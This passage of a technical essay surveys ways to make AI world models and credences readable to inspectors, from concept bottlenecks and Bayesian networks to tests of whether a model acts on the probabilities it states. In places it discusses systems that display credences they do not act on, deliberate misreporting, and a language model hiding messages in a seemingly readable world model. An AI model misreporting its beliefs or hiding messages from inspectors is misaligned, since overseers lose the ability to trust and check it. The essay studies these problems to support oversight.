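Early bottleneck models needed concept labels for every training example. *CHOQOLATE* explains that models trained to match images with text have removed this requirement, and *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes systems in which language models write the list of concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that such models still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks.

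Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has applied the idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Its chief executive claims in the post *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024, updated March 2026) that every prediction breaks down into contributions from about 33,000 concepts with training labels, 100,000 concepts that the model discovered, and a residual component. The company reports from its own tests that the model performs comparably to models trained on 1.5 to 7 times as much data, and that suppressing selected concepts reduced harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, a larger effect than fine-tuning on 10,000 examples.

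If the suppression result holds up, it is evidence that the concepts influence the output. But the residual component is a side channel, and the post gives no figure for how much of a typical prediction passes through it. The concepts also aren't credences in statements. Adebayo's examples include coffee, tenant-landlord law and British spelling, which describe what a text is about or how it is written. An inspector can't tell from a strong "coffee" concept whether the model believes that coffee is harmful.

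### A probabilistic model between the language model and the decision

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) proposes the Glassbox Framework, which places a Bayesian network between a language model and a decision. The language model reads documents and suggests values for variables that experts have defined. The network computes the probabilities that determine the decision, and a language model puts the result into words.

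The language model's readings enter as *virtual evidence*, which shifts a credence without fixing it at 0 or 1. Suppose the network gives an unemployed benefit applicant a 0.05 probability of having a regular income. The language model reports that the file shows one, and it is five times as likely to report this when the income exists as when it doesn't. The credence then rises to

$$\frac{5\times 0.05}{5\times 0.05+0.95}\approx 0.21$$

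If the network treated the report as certain, the credence would jump to 1.

Leonelli gives the hypothetical example of an application for benefits. The language model finds strong evidence that the applicant is unemployed, and weak signs of a regular income. The network flags the conflict, so the system prompts the language model to recheck the evidence about income. The final credences are 0.91 for unemployment, 0.83 for no regular income, 0.97 for residency, 0.88 for a sufficient contribution record, and 0.87 for eligibility.

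An applicant could dispute any of these numbers, and a reader can check them against one another. If the law requires all four conditions, the credence in eligibility can't be higher than 0.83, the lowest credence among the four. The credence given is higher, so either this network lets some applicants qualify without meeting every condition or the illustrative figures are incoherent. A written explanation from a language model would be much harder to check this way.

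The proposal has no implementation or experiments. Leonelli acknowledges that nobody has a sound method for turning a language model's scores for words into the likelihoods the network needs, or a rule for when to stop the repeated questioning. The system also rechecks only the readings that conflict with the network's assumptions, so it accepts mistaken readings that fit them. Leonelli warns that a badly specified network would produce orderly but wrong records, which officials might trust more than a bare answer from a language model.

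Experts specify how the network combines the evidence, so joint training can't teach it a private code. But information can still leak through the language model's readings of the evidence. Suppose the model judges the same payslips less favourably when the applicant has a foreign name. The name would then lower the credence in a sufficient contribution record, and the network would correctly turn that lower credence into a refusal. Every recorded step would be valid, so an auditor could find the fault only by comparing the readings with the original files, or by changing the name and running the application again.

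## Testing whether the readable credences drive behaviour

An engineer can tell from a system's code which numbers reach the planner, but not how the planner uses them if it is a trained network. The network might use a 0.16 as a probability or as a code for something else, or it might ignore it. Philosophers and economists have long faced the same problem with people, and some of them now apply their methods to language models.

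### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling a representation inside a language model a belief. A model can meet each condition to some degree. *Accuracy* requires that the decoded beliefs be mostly right on questions whose answers the model should know. *Coherence* requires that they roughly obey logic and probability and stay consistent when questions are reworded. *Uniformity* requires that one decoding method work for every subject, from cities to arithmetic. *Use* requires that the model rely on the representation to produce its output, in the way one relies on a belief.

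Accuracy can mislead when the test questions are too simple. Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that reached over 80% accuracy on a set of common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. Models also often give incoherent answers. In an example from *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% probability that a Democrat will win the 2028 US presidential election and, in a separate chat, 55% that someone who is not a Democrat will. Even coherence alone cannot identify beliefs, because other properties of sentences, such as "most Westerners believe this", can be just as coherent as truth.

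The designers of a belief store can ensure uniformity and coherence by computing every answer from one distribution, and they can check accuracy against outcomes. But the warehouse robot's unused model could meet all three conditions and still lack use, the condition that corresponds to faithfulness. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) points out that tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, although the snow knows nothing.

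Herrmann and Levinstein consider it hard to test whether a model uses a belief representation, because the model's output depends on its goals as well as its beliefs. True beliefs help both a model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive, but the two will write different things.

### Why choices alone do not fix credences

The difficulty has an exact mathematical form. Suppose a planner takes the action a with the highest expected utility, which is the sum over states s of P(s)U(a, s), and that its action doesn't affect which state is the real one. Pick any positive number k(s) for each state. Multiply each state's probability by k(s), divide by K = Σ k(s)P(s) so that the new probabilities sum to 1, and divide all the utilities in that state by k(s). The new expected utility is

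$$\sum_s \frac{k(s)P(s)}{K}\cdot\frac{U(a,s)}{k(s)}=\frac1K\sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s)$$

The factors k(s) cancel, so every action's expected utility changes by the same factor, 1/K. The planner therefore makes the same choices.

In the chemical plant, the credence in a leak after an alarm was 0.16, or 0.161 to three places. Suppose that continuing production costs 100 if there is a leak and nothing otherwise, and that stopping costs 10. Another system displays a credence of only 0.05, which means that its odds of a leak are lower by a factor of about 3.65. If its losses in the leak state are higher by the same factor, it acts identically:

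| Displayed credence in a leak | Cost of continuing (leak / no leak) | Cost of stopping (leak / no leak) | Expected cost of continuing | Expected cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.161 | 100 / 0 | 10 / 10 | 16.1 | 10.0 |
| 0.05 | 365 / 0 | 36.5 / 10 | 18.2 | 11.3 |

Both systems stop production, and in both the expected cost of continuing is 1.61 times the expected cost of stopping.

Stopping costs more in one state than in the other, but only the differences between actions within a state affect the choice. Subtracting 26.5 from both leak costs in the bottom row therefore doesn't change the choice. Stopping then costs 10 in either state, and continuing with a leak costs about 338, which are ordinary figures for a plant whose owners are very worried about leaks.

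More evidence won't reveal the difference either. Bayes' rule multiplies both systems' odds by the same amount, so their odds still differ by a factor of 3.65 after every later alarm or silence. One system stops when its credence is above 0.1 and the other when its credence is above about 0.03, and they always reach these thresholds together. Accident records might eventually show that 0.05 is too low, though there are no such records for a harm that has never happened. Even then, they wouldn't show whether the system underestimates the probability of a leak and penalises leaks heavily, or estimates the probability correctly and displays the wrong number.

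Readable credences therefore need readable or fixed utilities. If designers write the costs of 100, 0 and 10 into the code that compares the actions, a system that displays 0.05 and stops is not acting on the credence it displays, because continuing has an expected cost of only 5, while stopping costs 10. A planner trained on results doesn't allow this check. If the store's odds are too low by a factor of 3.65, training will teach the planner to stop when the display reads 0.03. The plant will run well, but everyone who reads the display will underestimate the danger.

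Readable credences add information even when the utilities are fixed. Bellot and colleagues assume that observers can see the utility of every result, and they still obtain only limits on what a system believes. In their medical example, the system's behaviour with the old patients narrows treatment B's expected advantage over treatment A among the new ones to between −0.4 and 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1, which doesn't rule out either treatment.

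### A second model inside the planner

A trained planner may also have its own knowledge that conflicts with the store. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and that the effects of those actions don't change over time. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other and always see which one it is in. The goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, such as "reach the pump, then close the valve", or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability. Its *policy*, the rule that gives its action for each history and goal, must be deterministic.

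Let P be the probability that some action in some state leads to a particular next state. Experimenters who know only the policy can then calculate an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

$$|\hat P-P|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

for any n above 1. They do this by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose they want to know how often a stiff valve opens when a robot turns it. They offer the robot two ways to succeed, and its first move commits it to one of them: the valve opens at most k times in 10 turns, or it opens more than k times. If the valve opens 3 times in 10 on average, a competent robot will bet on "more than" when k is 2 and on "at most" when k is 3. The switch puts the probability near 0.3. The rescaling trick doesn't defeat this method because the experimenters set the goals.

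With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.11 for an outcome with a probability of 0.5. For an outcome with a probability of 0.001, it is about 0.007, several times the probability. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent may not need to learn rare transitions. A planner could therefore be very capable in ordinary operation but know little about the accidents an inspector would ask about.

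A version of the method was tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's main condition. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

This is a problem for a design that puts a capable learned planner beside a readable store. Suppose the plant's store gives a repair to an old pipe a 0.9 chance of success. The planner, trained on thousands of maintenance jobs, may have learned that such repairs work only 6 times in 10, so it calls a contractor. An inspector reads 0.9, but the planner acts on the 0.6 in its weights, even if it also receives the 0.9 as an input. A bottleneck wouldn't help, because it doesn't remove what the planner learned in training.

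The theorem doesn't imply that every design contains a second model, because if fixed code plans by searching the store, the resulting policy encodes the store's own world model. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at goals it must reach in a single step without its policy revealing anything about the environment's probabilities. Training a planner only on single steps would therefore not force it to learn a model, though it might learn one anyway.

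The theorem also doesn't show that an agent consults the encoded model when it plans. It doesn't cover environments with latent variables, where a belief store is most useful. And it recovers the environment's true probabilities, which may differ from the agent's credences. To recover the credences, Richens and colleagues assume that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, rather than that it is actually competent. Under that assumption, engineers could infer a planner's credences in this way and compare them with the store. If they inferred 0.6 where the store has 0.9, they would know the planner was using the second model.

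### Editing a stored credence

A tester can check more directly whether the planner uses a stored credence by editing it, working out from the known utilities which action the new value implies, and seeing whether the planner takes that action. With the plant's costs, the planner should stop production at any credence above 0.1. If the tester sets the credence to 0.16, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.05 in turn, the planner should stop production at the first two values and continue at the last two.

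The tester has to predict at what credence the action will change, as well as the direction of the change. A planner that had learned to stop at credences of 0.03 or above would pass a test that only checked whether lower credences made stopping rarer. It would fail the test above because it would still stop at 0.08 and 0.05.

The edit should also leave the rest of the store consistent. A tester can lower the prior probability of a leak from 0.01 to 0.0028 and let the inference program recompute everything, which brings the credence after an alarm down to 0.05. Overwriting only the final number would give the planner a combination of values that never occurred in training, which might itself cause odd behaviour. Richens and colleagues raise a related problem for researchers who edit a network's internal activity to prove that it has a world model. The network already needs something like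 a causal model to behave sensibly under such edits, so the proof risks being circular. A failed test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that a belief doesn't drive behaviour, because a system may use the belief in normal operation but handle the edited version badly.

In an ordinary language model, a tester can't be sure that an edit changes the intended belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, then asking the model what to take out in the rain. If it switches from an umbrella to a newspaper, that is evidence that it uses the representation to make decisions. But the tester first has to find the right pattern of activity, and can only roughly predict the model's choice without knowing its goals. A belief store with fixed utilities removes both problems, because the tester knows where the credence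 is stored and what the system's goals are.

Few published experiments edit an explicit belief store. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes one, in which a model predicts where another agent is heading from entries that record which of 24 places the agent believes to be open. Changing the entry for the agent's actual goal to "closed" reliably lowered the predicted probability that the agent would go there, including for agents new to the model, though the drops were fairly small. The experiment shows that a learned model can respond properly to edited beliefs, but because those beliefs belong to another agent, it doesn't test whether a system's own credences drive its choices.

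Passing the editing test shows that the planner responds to a credence by the right amount in the decisions tested, but other things may also influence those decisions. To check for this, the tester can hold the store fixed and change the raw sensor readings. Any change in the action would reveal a side channel. Large edits can also miss leakage, since changing a credence from 0.73 to 0.2 erases any information encoded in the second decimal place. Neither test can find a belief that has no entry in the store. For example, if the plant's planner has learned to recognise sabotage but the store has no variable for it, the tester has no credence to edit.

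### Asking for a probability, then for a decision

Most language models have no store to edit, so researchers ask for a probability and check whether the model's decisions fit it. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models this way in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and measured each model's credence in two ways, by asking for a number and by reading the probabilities the model assigned to answering "true" or "false". They then showed the model the market's probability, gave it some capital, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs.

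No model in any setting bet on the side its credence favoured at the market's price more than 79% of the time, and in many settings the GPT-4o models bet on the wrong side more than half the time. When the instructions asked for the cautious betting that logarithmic utility implies, most models' bets were further from the ideal than not betting at all. Most models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so they understood the task. Seeing the market price might reasonably have changed their credences, but that explains small bets better than bets on the wrong side.

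Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong. A consistent model should abandon its answer more often when its confidence is low. GPT-4o mostly did, scoring 0.84 on a scale from −1 to 1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. On one set of factual questions, Llama scored −0.89 when the researchers measured confidence from its answer probabilities, which means it tended to abandon answers more often when it was more confident in them.

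*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents two tests that require no assumption about a model's utilities. Suppose a model reports a 0.3 probability of disease for each of 100 patients and, in separate conversations, diagnoses 20 of them as ill. If the 0.3 reflected all the model's information about each patient, the disease would be about equally common among those 20 and the other 80. If 12 of the 20 have it but only 18 of the 80 do, the diagnoses contain information that the reported probabilities left out. The second test checks whether the model's choices shift steadily in one direction as its reported probability rises.

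The researchers applied both tests to four medical tasks and four models: GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In all 16 combinations, the decisions contained information about the true diagnosis that the reported probability did not. Adding the decision to the reported probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama, but only 5% to 6% for the others. Choices clearly followed the reported probability in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly departed from it in one.

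Because the tests don't use utilities, they can miss some misreporting. A model that held a credence of 0.161 but reported 0.05, and lowered the odds in all its other reports by the same factor, would pass both tests, because its reports would still put the patients in the right order. Yamin and colleagues accept that a pass only means the tests failed to refute the report, and that a sophisticated system could misreport deliberately.

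*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* deals with part of this problem by putting the utilities in the prompt. The researchers gave each model 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they used 16 separate prompts, asking how likely something was in 3 and asking for a decision in 13. In some decision prompts, they told the model to act if the probability was above a stated threshold, such as 20%. In others, they described costs or a bet that implied the same threshold.

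For the most capable models, a single number per case, inferred from some of the model's answers, correctly predicted the order of its remaining answers about 80% to 95% of the time. In the best models, the stated probability alone accounted for over 90% of this predictive power. GPT-5.6 Terra also switched its decisions close to the thresholds in the prompts, which is evidence that its stated probabilities are on the right scale as well as in the right order. Weaker models often needed a higher credence to act when the prompt described the decision as a bet.

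These results are much better than those of Pal and colleagues, probably in part because the models are newer. However, they cover only single decisions with two possible states. They show that the stated probabilities predict the model's decisions, but not that the model uses them to decide. Each probability and each decision came from a separate prompt, so the stated probability can't have caused the decision. Presumably both came from the same computation in the weights, and nothing in the model's design would keep them consistent after further training.

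The credence can also change while the model reasons. In a smaller experiment with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, the researchers had each model write several lines of reasoning about a case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which reasoning the model had written. An inspector who asks a fresh copy of a model may therefore get a credence quite different from the one the model acted on.

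## Whether people can understand what the store says

Even if a planner acts on exactly the credences that people read, readers may misunderstand them. The store may contain too many variables for anyone to review. A variable's name may not match what the variable tracks. Or the system may model the world using concepts that people don't have.

### More variables than anyone can review

Nobody has written out everything a language model knows, but attempts to list the concepts inside one indicate the scale. Researchers often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that redescribes a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained one with 131,000 features on a single component of Llama 3 8B, a small language model. An inspector who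 spent a minute on each feature would need about 2,200 hours, more than a working year, to review them all. There are also about 8.6 billion pairs of features that might interact.

A store written in English could be just as unmanageable. A commenter on *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an earlier essay by Ruthenis, suggested that an agent could keep its world model in ordinary language, equations and code. Ruthenis replied that forcing such a model to stay readable would probably produce terabytes of interconnected text. One terabyte of English is roughly 170 billion words, which would take a person almost 1,300 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break.

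### A variable called "harm"

Suppose developers train a model to predict events in a factory and include a variable called "harm". They have a million hourly records, and inspectors have labelled 2,000 of them. In every labelled case of harm, someone had a cut, a burn or a fall, and a colleague called an ambulance. Training minimises

$$L=\sum_{\text{all records}}\ell_{\text{prediction}}+\lambda\sum_{\text{labelled records}}\ell_{\text{label}}$$

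where λ sets how much the labels count. The records include gate logs and phone calls, which ambulance visits explain better than injuries do. If tracking ambulances instead of injuries lowers the prediction loss by 0.01 per record, the total falls by 10,000. The label loss stays the same because injuries and ambulances coincide in all 2,000 labelled records. A larger λ doesn't help, since both meanings fit every label.

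Later, solvent vapour slowly damages the workers' lungs. Nobody calls an ambulance, and the store returns 0.01 for "harm". The variable tracks something other than harm, and 0.01 may be a good credence that an ambulance will come. Unlike a leaky variable, it doesn't carry a hidden message alongside its stated meaning.

Statisticians have long known about this problem. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt's 1984 warning about factor analysis, which summarises many measurements using a few hidden factors. Investigators name a factor and then treat it as real. Everitt's example is "verbal ability", which in such a model is only shorthand for the correlations among certain tests. In the factory, "harm" is similarly shorthand for something the labelled accidents had in common.

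Further training may not change what concepts mean very much. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) compared versions of a language model from different stages of training and found that their concepts stayed closely aligned, with scores above 0.8. The paper suggests that most concepts form during the first, largest stage. But the average could be high even if the one variable a guardrail uses had changed.

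### Concepts with no human equivalent

*Introduction to inaccessible information* uses the example of asking an AI system why Alice is coughing. The system's best explanation is exotic nanobots, which people's model of the world does not include. If the system translates this into the nearest human category, it answers that Alice is sick.

The store's answer can be true but leave out what matters most. Suppose the store gives a credence of 0.9 to both "Alice is sick" and "Ben is sick". Ben has flu, while Alice is in a state N that will soon spread to the whole town. An inspector who can ask only about sickness gets the same number for both.

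A commenter objected to such examples because naming the missing concept shows that people can represent it. Nanobots are indeed easy to explain. In a real case of ontology mismatch, the inspector might learn only that Alice has an unknown condition N that will confuse ordinary diagnosis. That would still be useful, because it relates N to things people understand.

### The argument that world models will be readable

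Ruthenis's essay argues that advanced systems will have readable world models even if nobody designs them that way. The argument has four premises:

1. Capable systems learn a world model because the best action often depends on things they can't observe directly. A self-driving car can ignore planes overhead, but it should notice heavy clouds because they may bring rain.
2. The world model is a single module because facts about one subject often matter for another. If a system argues with someone while playing chess against them, the argument may explain their mistakes on the board. A planner can't know in advance which facts it will need, so it needs access to all of them.
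3. The module stores its concepts in a consistent format because the planner and many other parts of the system have to read them. Someone who worked out the format could then decode the whole module at once.
4. The concepts are ones that people already have or could learn. This follows from the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that efficient ways of summarising the world depend mostly on the world itself, so different minds will tend to find the same ones.

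Ruthenis concedes that current language models provide evidence against the second premise. Researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then wrote about the tower as if it were there, but didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. Edits to facts about cheese also didn't carry over to particular cheeses. Ruthenis suspects that researchers have overlooked a unified world model, that today's systems aren't yet capable enough to need one, or both. Either could be true, but if both explanations are allowed, almost no result from current systems would count against the premise.

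The fourth premise matters most for designers who build a belief store, because they can impose the module and its format themselves. People can know the format and still not know what the variables mean.

In the 2025 *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis considers the possibility that the shortest description of the world uses an unfamiliar language. The description would first have to define that language in terms people know, such as Python. Ruthenis argues that the shortest definition would be a chain of small steps, each understandable given the ones before, so reading it would be like learning new physics from a textbook. This may be too hopeful, since programmers who compete to write the shortest code often produce something almost unreadable. Ruthenis expects some of this and hopes practical adjustments will limit it. A researcher who works on generating programs from data replied that natural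 abstractions research seemed to show only that a readable world model might be possible in principle, and asked whether the research had produced practical algorithms.

### When translation is guaranteed

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one agent's concept can always be computed from another's. Let Alice stand for people and Bob for an AI system. Each has a probabilistic model of two observables, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, such as the detailed states of the gas at opposite ends of a tank. Each model also has a latent variable, Λ<sub>A</sub> for Alice and Λ<sub>B</sub> for Bob. The theorem uses three conditions:

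- *Agreement on observables*: Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, though they may disagree about other things.
- *Mediation*: each latent variable explains everything the two observables have in common, so X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> are independent given Λ<sub>A</sub>, and also given Λ<sub>B</sub>.
- *Redundancy*: either observable alone is enough to work out Alice's latent variable, so Λ<sub>A</sub> = f<sub>1</sub>(X<sub>1</sub>) = f<sub>2</sub>(X<sub>2</sub>) for some functions f<sub>1</sub> and f<sub>2</sub>.

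A latent variable that meets the last two conditions is a *natural latent*. Temperature approximately qualifies, because a measurement at either end of the tank reveals it and the detailed states of the two ends are otherwise almost unrelated.

Suppose Bob's latent variable has the value b. By mediation, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> are independent given b, so f<sub>1</sub>(X<sub>1</sub>) and f<sub>2</sub>(X<sub>2</sub>) are too. But they are always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Each value of b therefore determines a single value of Λ<sub>A</sub>. This means Alice's temperature can be computed from Bob's description of the gas, however strange that description is.

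The guarantee also requires redundancy. Bob could use either X<sub>1</sub> or X<sub>2</sub> as his latent variable, since both satisfy mediation. A concept that can be computed from whichever latent variable Bob uses must therefore be computable from each observable alone.

The conditions need to hold only approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The same side is nearly always more common in both batches, and seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the other. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the first batch, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

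### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem shows that a translation exists but doesn't provide it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents, and that some sets of observables have no natural latent.

The conditions are also likely to fail in cases that matter for safety. People may want an AI system because it predicts things better than they do, but the theorem doesn't apply to observables on which they and the system disagree. The redundancy condition fails for a harm that leaves only one trace, such as a falsified safety record that can be detected only from a single altered log entry. Even when people's concepts can be computed from the system's, the system may have other concepts, such as N, that can't be computed from people's concepts.

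Commenters on Ruthenis's essay raise related doubts. One points out that the natural abstraction hypothesis makes a concept readable only if the concept has a natural abstraction, the system devotes enough capacity to learning it properly, and people can understand it. This commenter thinks all three conditions are reasonably likely to hold for trees and dogs. Another is optimistic about chairs but pessimistic about human values, and even about "humans" if the word has to cover minds uploaded to computers.

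A third commenter expects a world model to contain several rough copies of the same human concept. A factory model might have separate variables for injuries, compensation claims and lost working days, all of which resemble "harm". The way developers train the model could affect which of these it learns. Ruthenis replies that this would contradict the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the essay assumes.

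### Do different networks learn the same concepts?

If the hypothesis is right, separately trained networks should develop matching concepts. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks become more alike as they grow more capable. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, attribute much of the evidence to flaws in measurement. Some standard similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common, and searching many pairs of layers for the best match raises them further. To estimate how high each score would be by chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that they no longer matched. Once they corrected for this, the trend towards overall similarity largely disappeared.

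Networks still agreed about which items are close to each other. To measure this, researchers take an item, list the items that each of two networks treats as most similar to it, and count how many appear on both lists. With 1,000 items and lists of 10, unrelated networks would share about 1% of these neighbours by chance. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends to the links that connect all the items into a single structure, but is much weaker for distances. This agreement might help a translator find roughly where "injury" lies in a system's model, but not determine whether the concept includes slow lung damage.

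Comparisons of language models also give mixed results. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports aligning the internal representations of models trained separately on different languages. *SharedSAE* (2026) fitted one list of features to four models, and 88 of the 90 features matched the same concept in all four. However, a method designed to find shared features can't establish that most of a model's concepts are shared. *Beyond Linear Concepts* found only limited matches between Qwen and Llama models. *From Stories to Features* (2026) found that three models related concepts to one another in similar ways, but for two of them, the lists of the 20 words most strongly linked to the same concept had only about one word in common on average. Word fragments and words from other languages accounted for part of the difference.

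Even the same network can yield different lists of concepts. When Paulo and Belrose repeated their training from different random starting points, only 30% of the 131,000 features were shared. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features that matched between two runs fell from 92% for lists of 512 features to 55% for lists of 32,768. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues give a partly reassuring explanation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). The features that reappear carry most of the useful information, while the others divide the same underlying structure differently each time, as two maps can cover the same ground with different grids.

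These studies compare networks with one another, not with people. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar internal structures don't settle what a representation is about. If several networks learned from the same vault camera, they might all have a variable that is high for both real diamonds and perfect fakes, so finding it in all of them would be no reason to call it "diamond".

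### Asking about a few consequences

An inspector may not need to read the whole store if a few queries cover the harms that matter. Such queries could also avoid some ontology mismatches. Christiano argues that people may not need to understand a system's strangest concepts if they can understand the consequences. In the nanobot example, asking whether many people in the town will fall ill next month would distinguish Alice's case from Ben's.

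The meanings of the words in those few queries then become critical. In the factory, developers could label cases of solvent poisoning, so that tracking ambulance calls no longer fits every label. But they can do this only for kinds of harm they have thought of. Separating facts from people's claims, as Scientist AI does, wouldn't solve this either, since an ambulance call is also a fact.

Developers could also fit a translation using concepts they understand and then test it on others. *Double Trouble* (2026) used 3,000 common English words to align pairs of language models and tested the result on 1,000 other English concepts. Some models had learned only English, and others had also learned a second language. In all 32 comparisons, the bilingual models differed more from the English-only models in where they placed the test concepts than English-only models with different random starting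 points differed from each other. These differences might still be small in practice, but a translation that works for common words can be less accurate for others.

### AI systems as readers

A language model could label 131,000 features much faster than a person, but people would need a reason to trust its labels. It might give a plausible label instead of a true one, which would bring back the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. *Introduction to inaccessible information* describes automated overseers as risky if people can't understand them.

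People can check individual labels without trusting the system that wrote them. If the system labels a variable "injury", engineers can find hours when someone was hurt but nobody called an ambulance, and see whether the variable's credence rises. Checking a random sample works well if errors are common. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a sample of 300 will include at least one error about 95% of the time. But if the only wrong label is the one on "harm", a sample of the same size has about a 0.2% chance of including it. Engineers should therefore check every variable that the guardrail uses.

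One commenter on Ruthenis's essay proposes using AI systems to help build a readable world model and then discarding them. Developers would train a new planner only in simulations run from that model, without the original data. This would reduce the risk that the planner learns a second world model that conflicts with the store. However, any errors the discarded systems made would remain in the world model. Ruthenis also warns that a language model could hide messages in a world model that looks readable, so people would have to check for them before training the planner.

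## What readable designs cost in capability

A readable belief store can still be impractical. Someone has to write the model or gather the data to learn it, each query takes computing time, some facts won't fit the store's format, and the finished system may do its job worse than an opaque one. Researchers have measured this loss of performance most directly. A concept bottleneck, for example, performed no worse on knee X-rays but lost at least 2.4 percentage points of accuracy on birds. The evidence on computing time consists of proofs about the worst case and timings of particular systems. The clearest figures on the effort of writing a model come from one very long project. What a format leaves out is harder to measure.

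### An agent built from labelled objects

In *AXIOM* (2025), Heins and colleagues test a game-playing agent that contains no neural network. AXIOM divides each frame of a game into objects and stores each object's position, colour, shape and speed. It predicts motion from a growing list of simple patterns, such as falling or sliding, that all objects share. It also learns what tends to happen when one type of object comes near another, including whether the player gains or loses a point. AXIOM adds a component when no existing one fits the data, and every 500 frames it tries to merge similar components. To choose an action, it simulates 512 action sequences, scores each by expected reward and by how much AXIOM would learn, and takes the first action of the highest-scoring one.

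The researchers compared AXIOM with two neural networks. BBF learns which actions lead to higher scores without modelling the game, while DreamerV3 learns a world model in its weights. All three played ten simple arcade games for 10,000 steps each, gaining a point for each success and losing one for each failure. The table gives the average total score over ten runs.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
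|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate (fly between pipes) | −90 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce (Pong) | 27 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross (cross a busy road) | −68 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive (avoid other cars) | −49 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode (catch bombs) | 180 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits (catch fruit, avoid rocks) | 182 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold (collect coins, avoid dogs) | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt (collect items, avoid obstacles) | 206 | 4 | 6 |
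| Impact (Breakout) | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump (jump over obstacles) | −55 | −96 | −55 |

AXIOM had the highest average in six games and tied for the highest in two. It came last in Cross and Drive, although the paper describes it as at least on par in every game. Its leads in Bounce and Impact are small compared with the variation between runs. A version of AXIOM that placed no value on learning had the best average in Cross, −7, because it stopped trying to cross the road after a few collisions.

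AXIOM's model had 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Updating the model took 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3. But AXIOM spent another 252 to 534 milliseconds per step querying its model to plan, which was over 90% of its time. Heins and colleagues report that a full run took about 30 minutes for AXIOM or BBF and 2.5 hours for DreamerV3, though AXIOM's step times add up to at least 45 minutes.

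Readability was useful in one experiment. When the researchers changed every object's colour halfway through a run, AXIOM treated the recoloured objects as new ones and often played worse for a while. Because the researchers knew which variables stored colour, they could make AXIOM identify objects by shape alone. This prevented the drop in performance in the game Explode, but didn't help in games where rewards and obstacles have the same shape.

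These results are hard to extend to larger problems because the games suit the agent. The same team created both, and the games contain single-colour shapes that move smoothly and interact rarely, as AXIOM's design assumes. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they engineered these assumptions by hand, and they leave Atari games and Minecraft to future work. AXIOM's average rose in nine of the ten games when the researchers also fixed the distance at which objects interact, but they had to tune that distance to the game.

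The neural networks may also catch up with more training. After 100,000 steps of Hunt, BBF played about as well as AXIOM had after 10,000, while DreamerV3 had barely improved. In Gold, both networks improved but stayed below AXIOM's level. At Pong, a network overtook PoE-World after enough training. These comparisons support the claim that explicit models can need less data, but they don't show that such models can eventually perform as well as neural networks.

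### The smallest world model

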